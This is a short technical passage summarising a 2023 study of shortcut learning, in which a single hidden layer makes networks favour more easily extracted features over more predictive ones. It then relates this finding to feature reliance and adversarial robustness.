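In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied the more general question of which features models rely on. Their data had two features, one that predicts the label better and one that is more available, meaning easier for a model to extract from the input. Linear models showed little bias towards the more available feature, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to produce that bias.

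This agrees with Li and Li's model, where an early lead grows into near-total reliance on one feature. It also means a linear model can understate how unevenly a network divides its weight among features. However, a stronger bias towards available features could make a network either more or less robust than the linear model predicts, because available features are not always fragile. A feature that is available because it is large is harder for an attacker to overturn.
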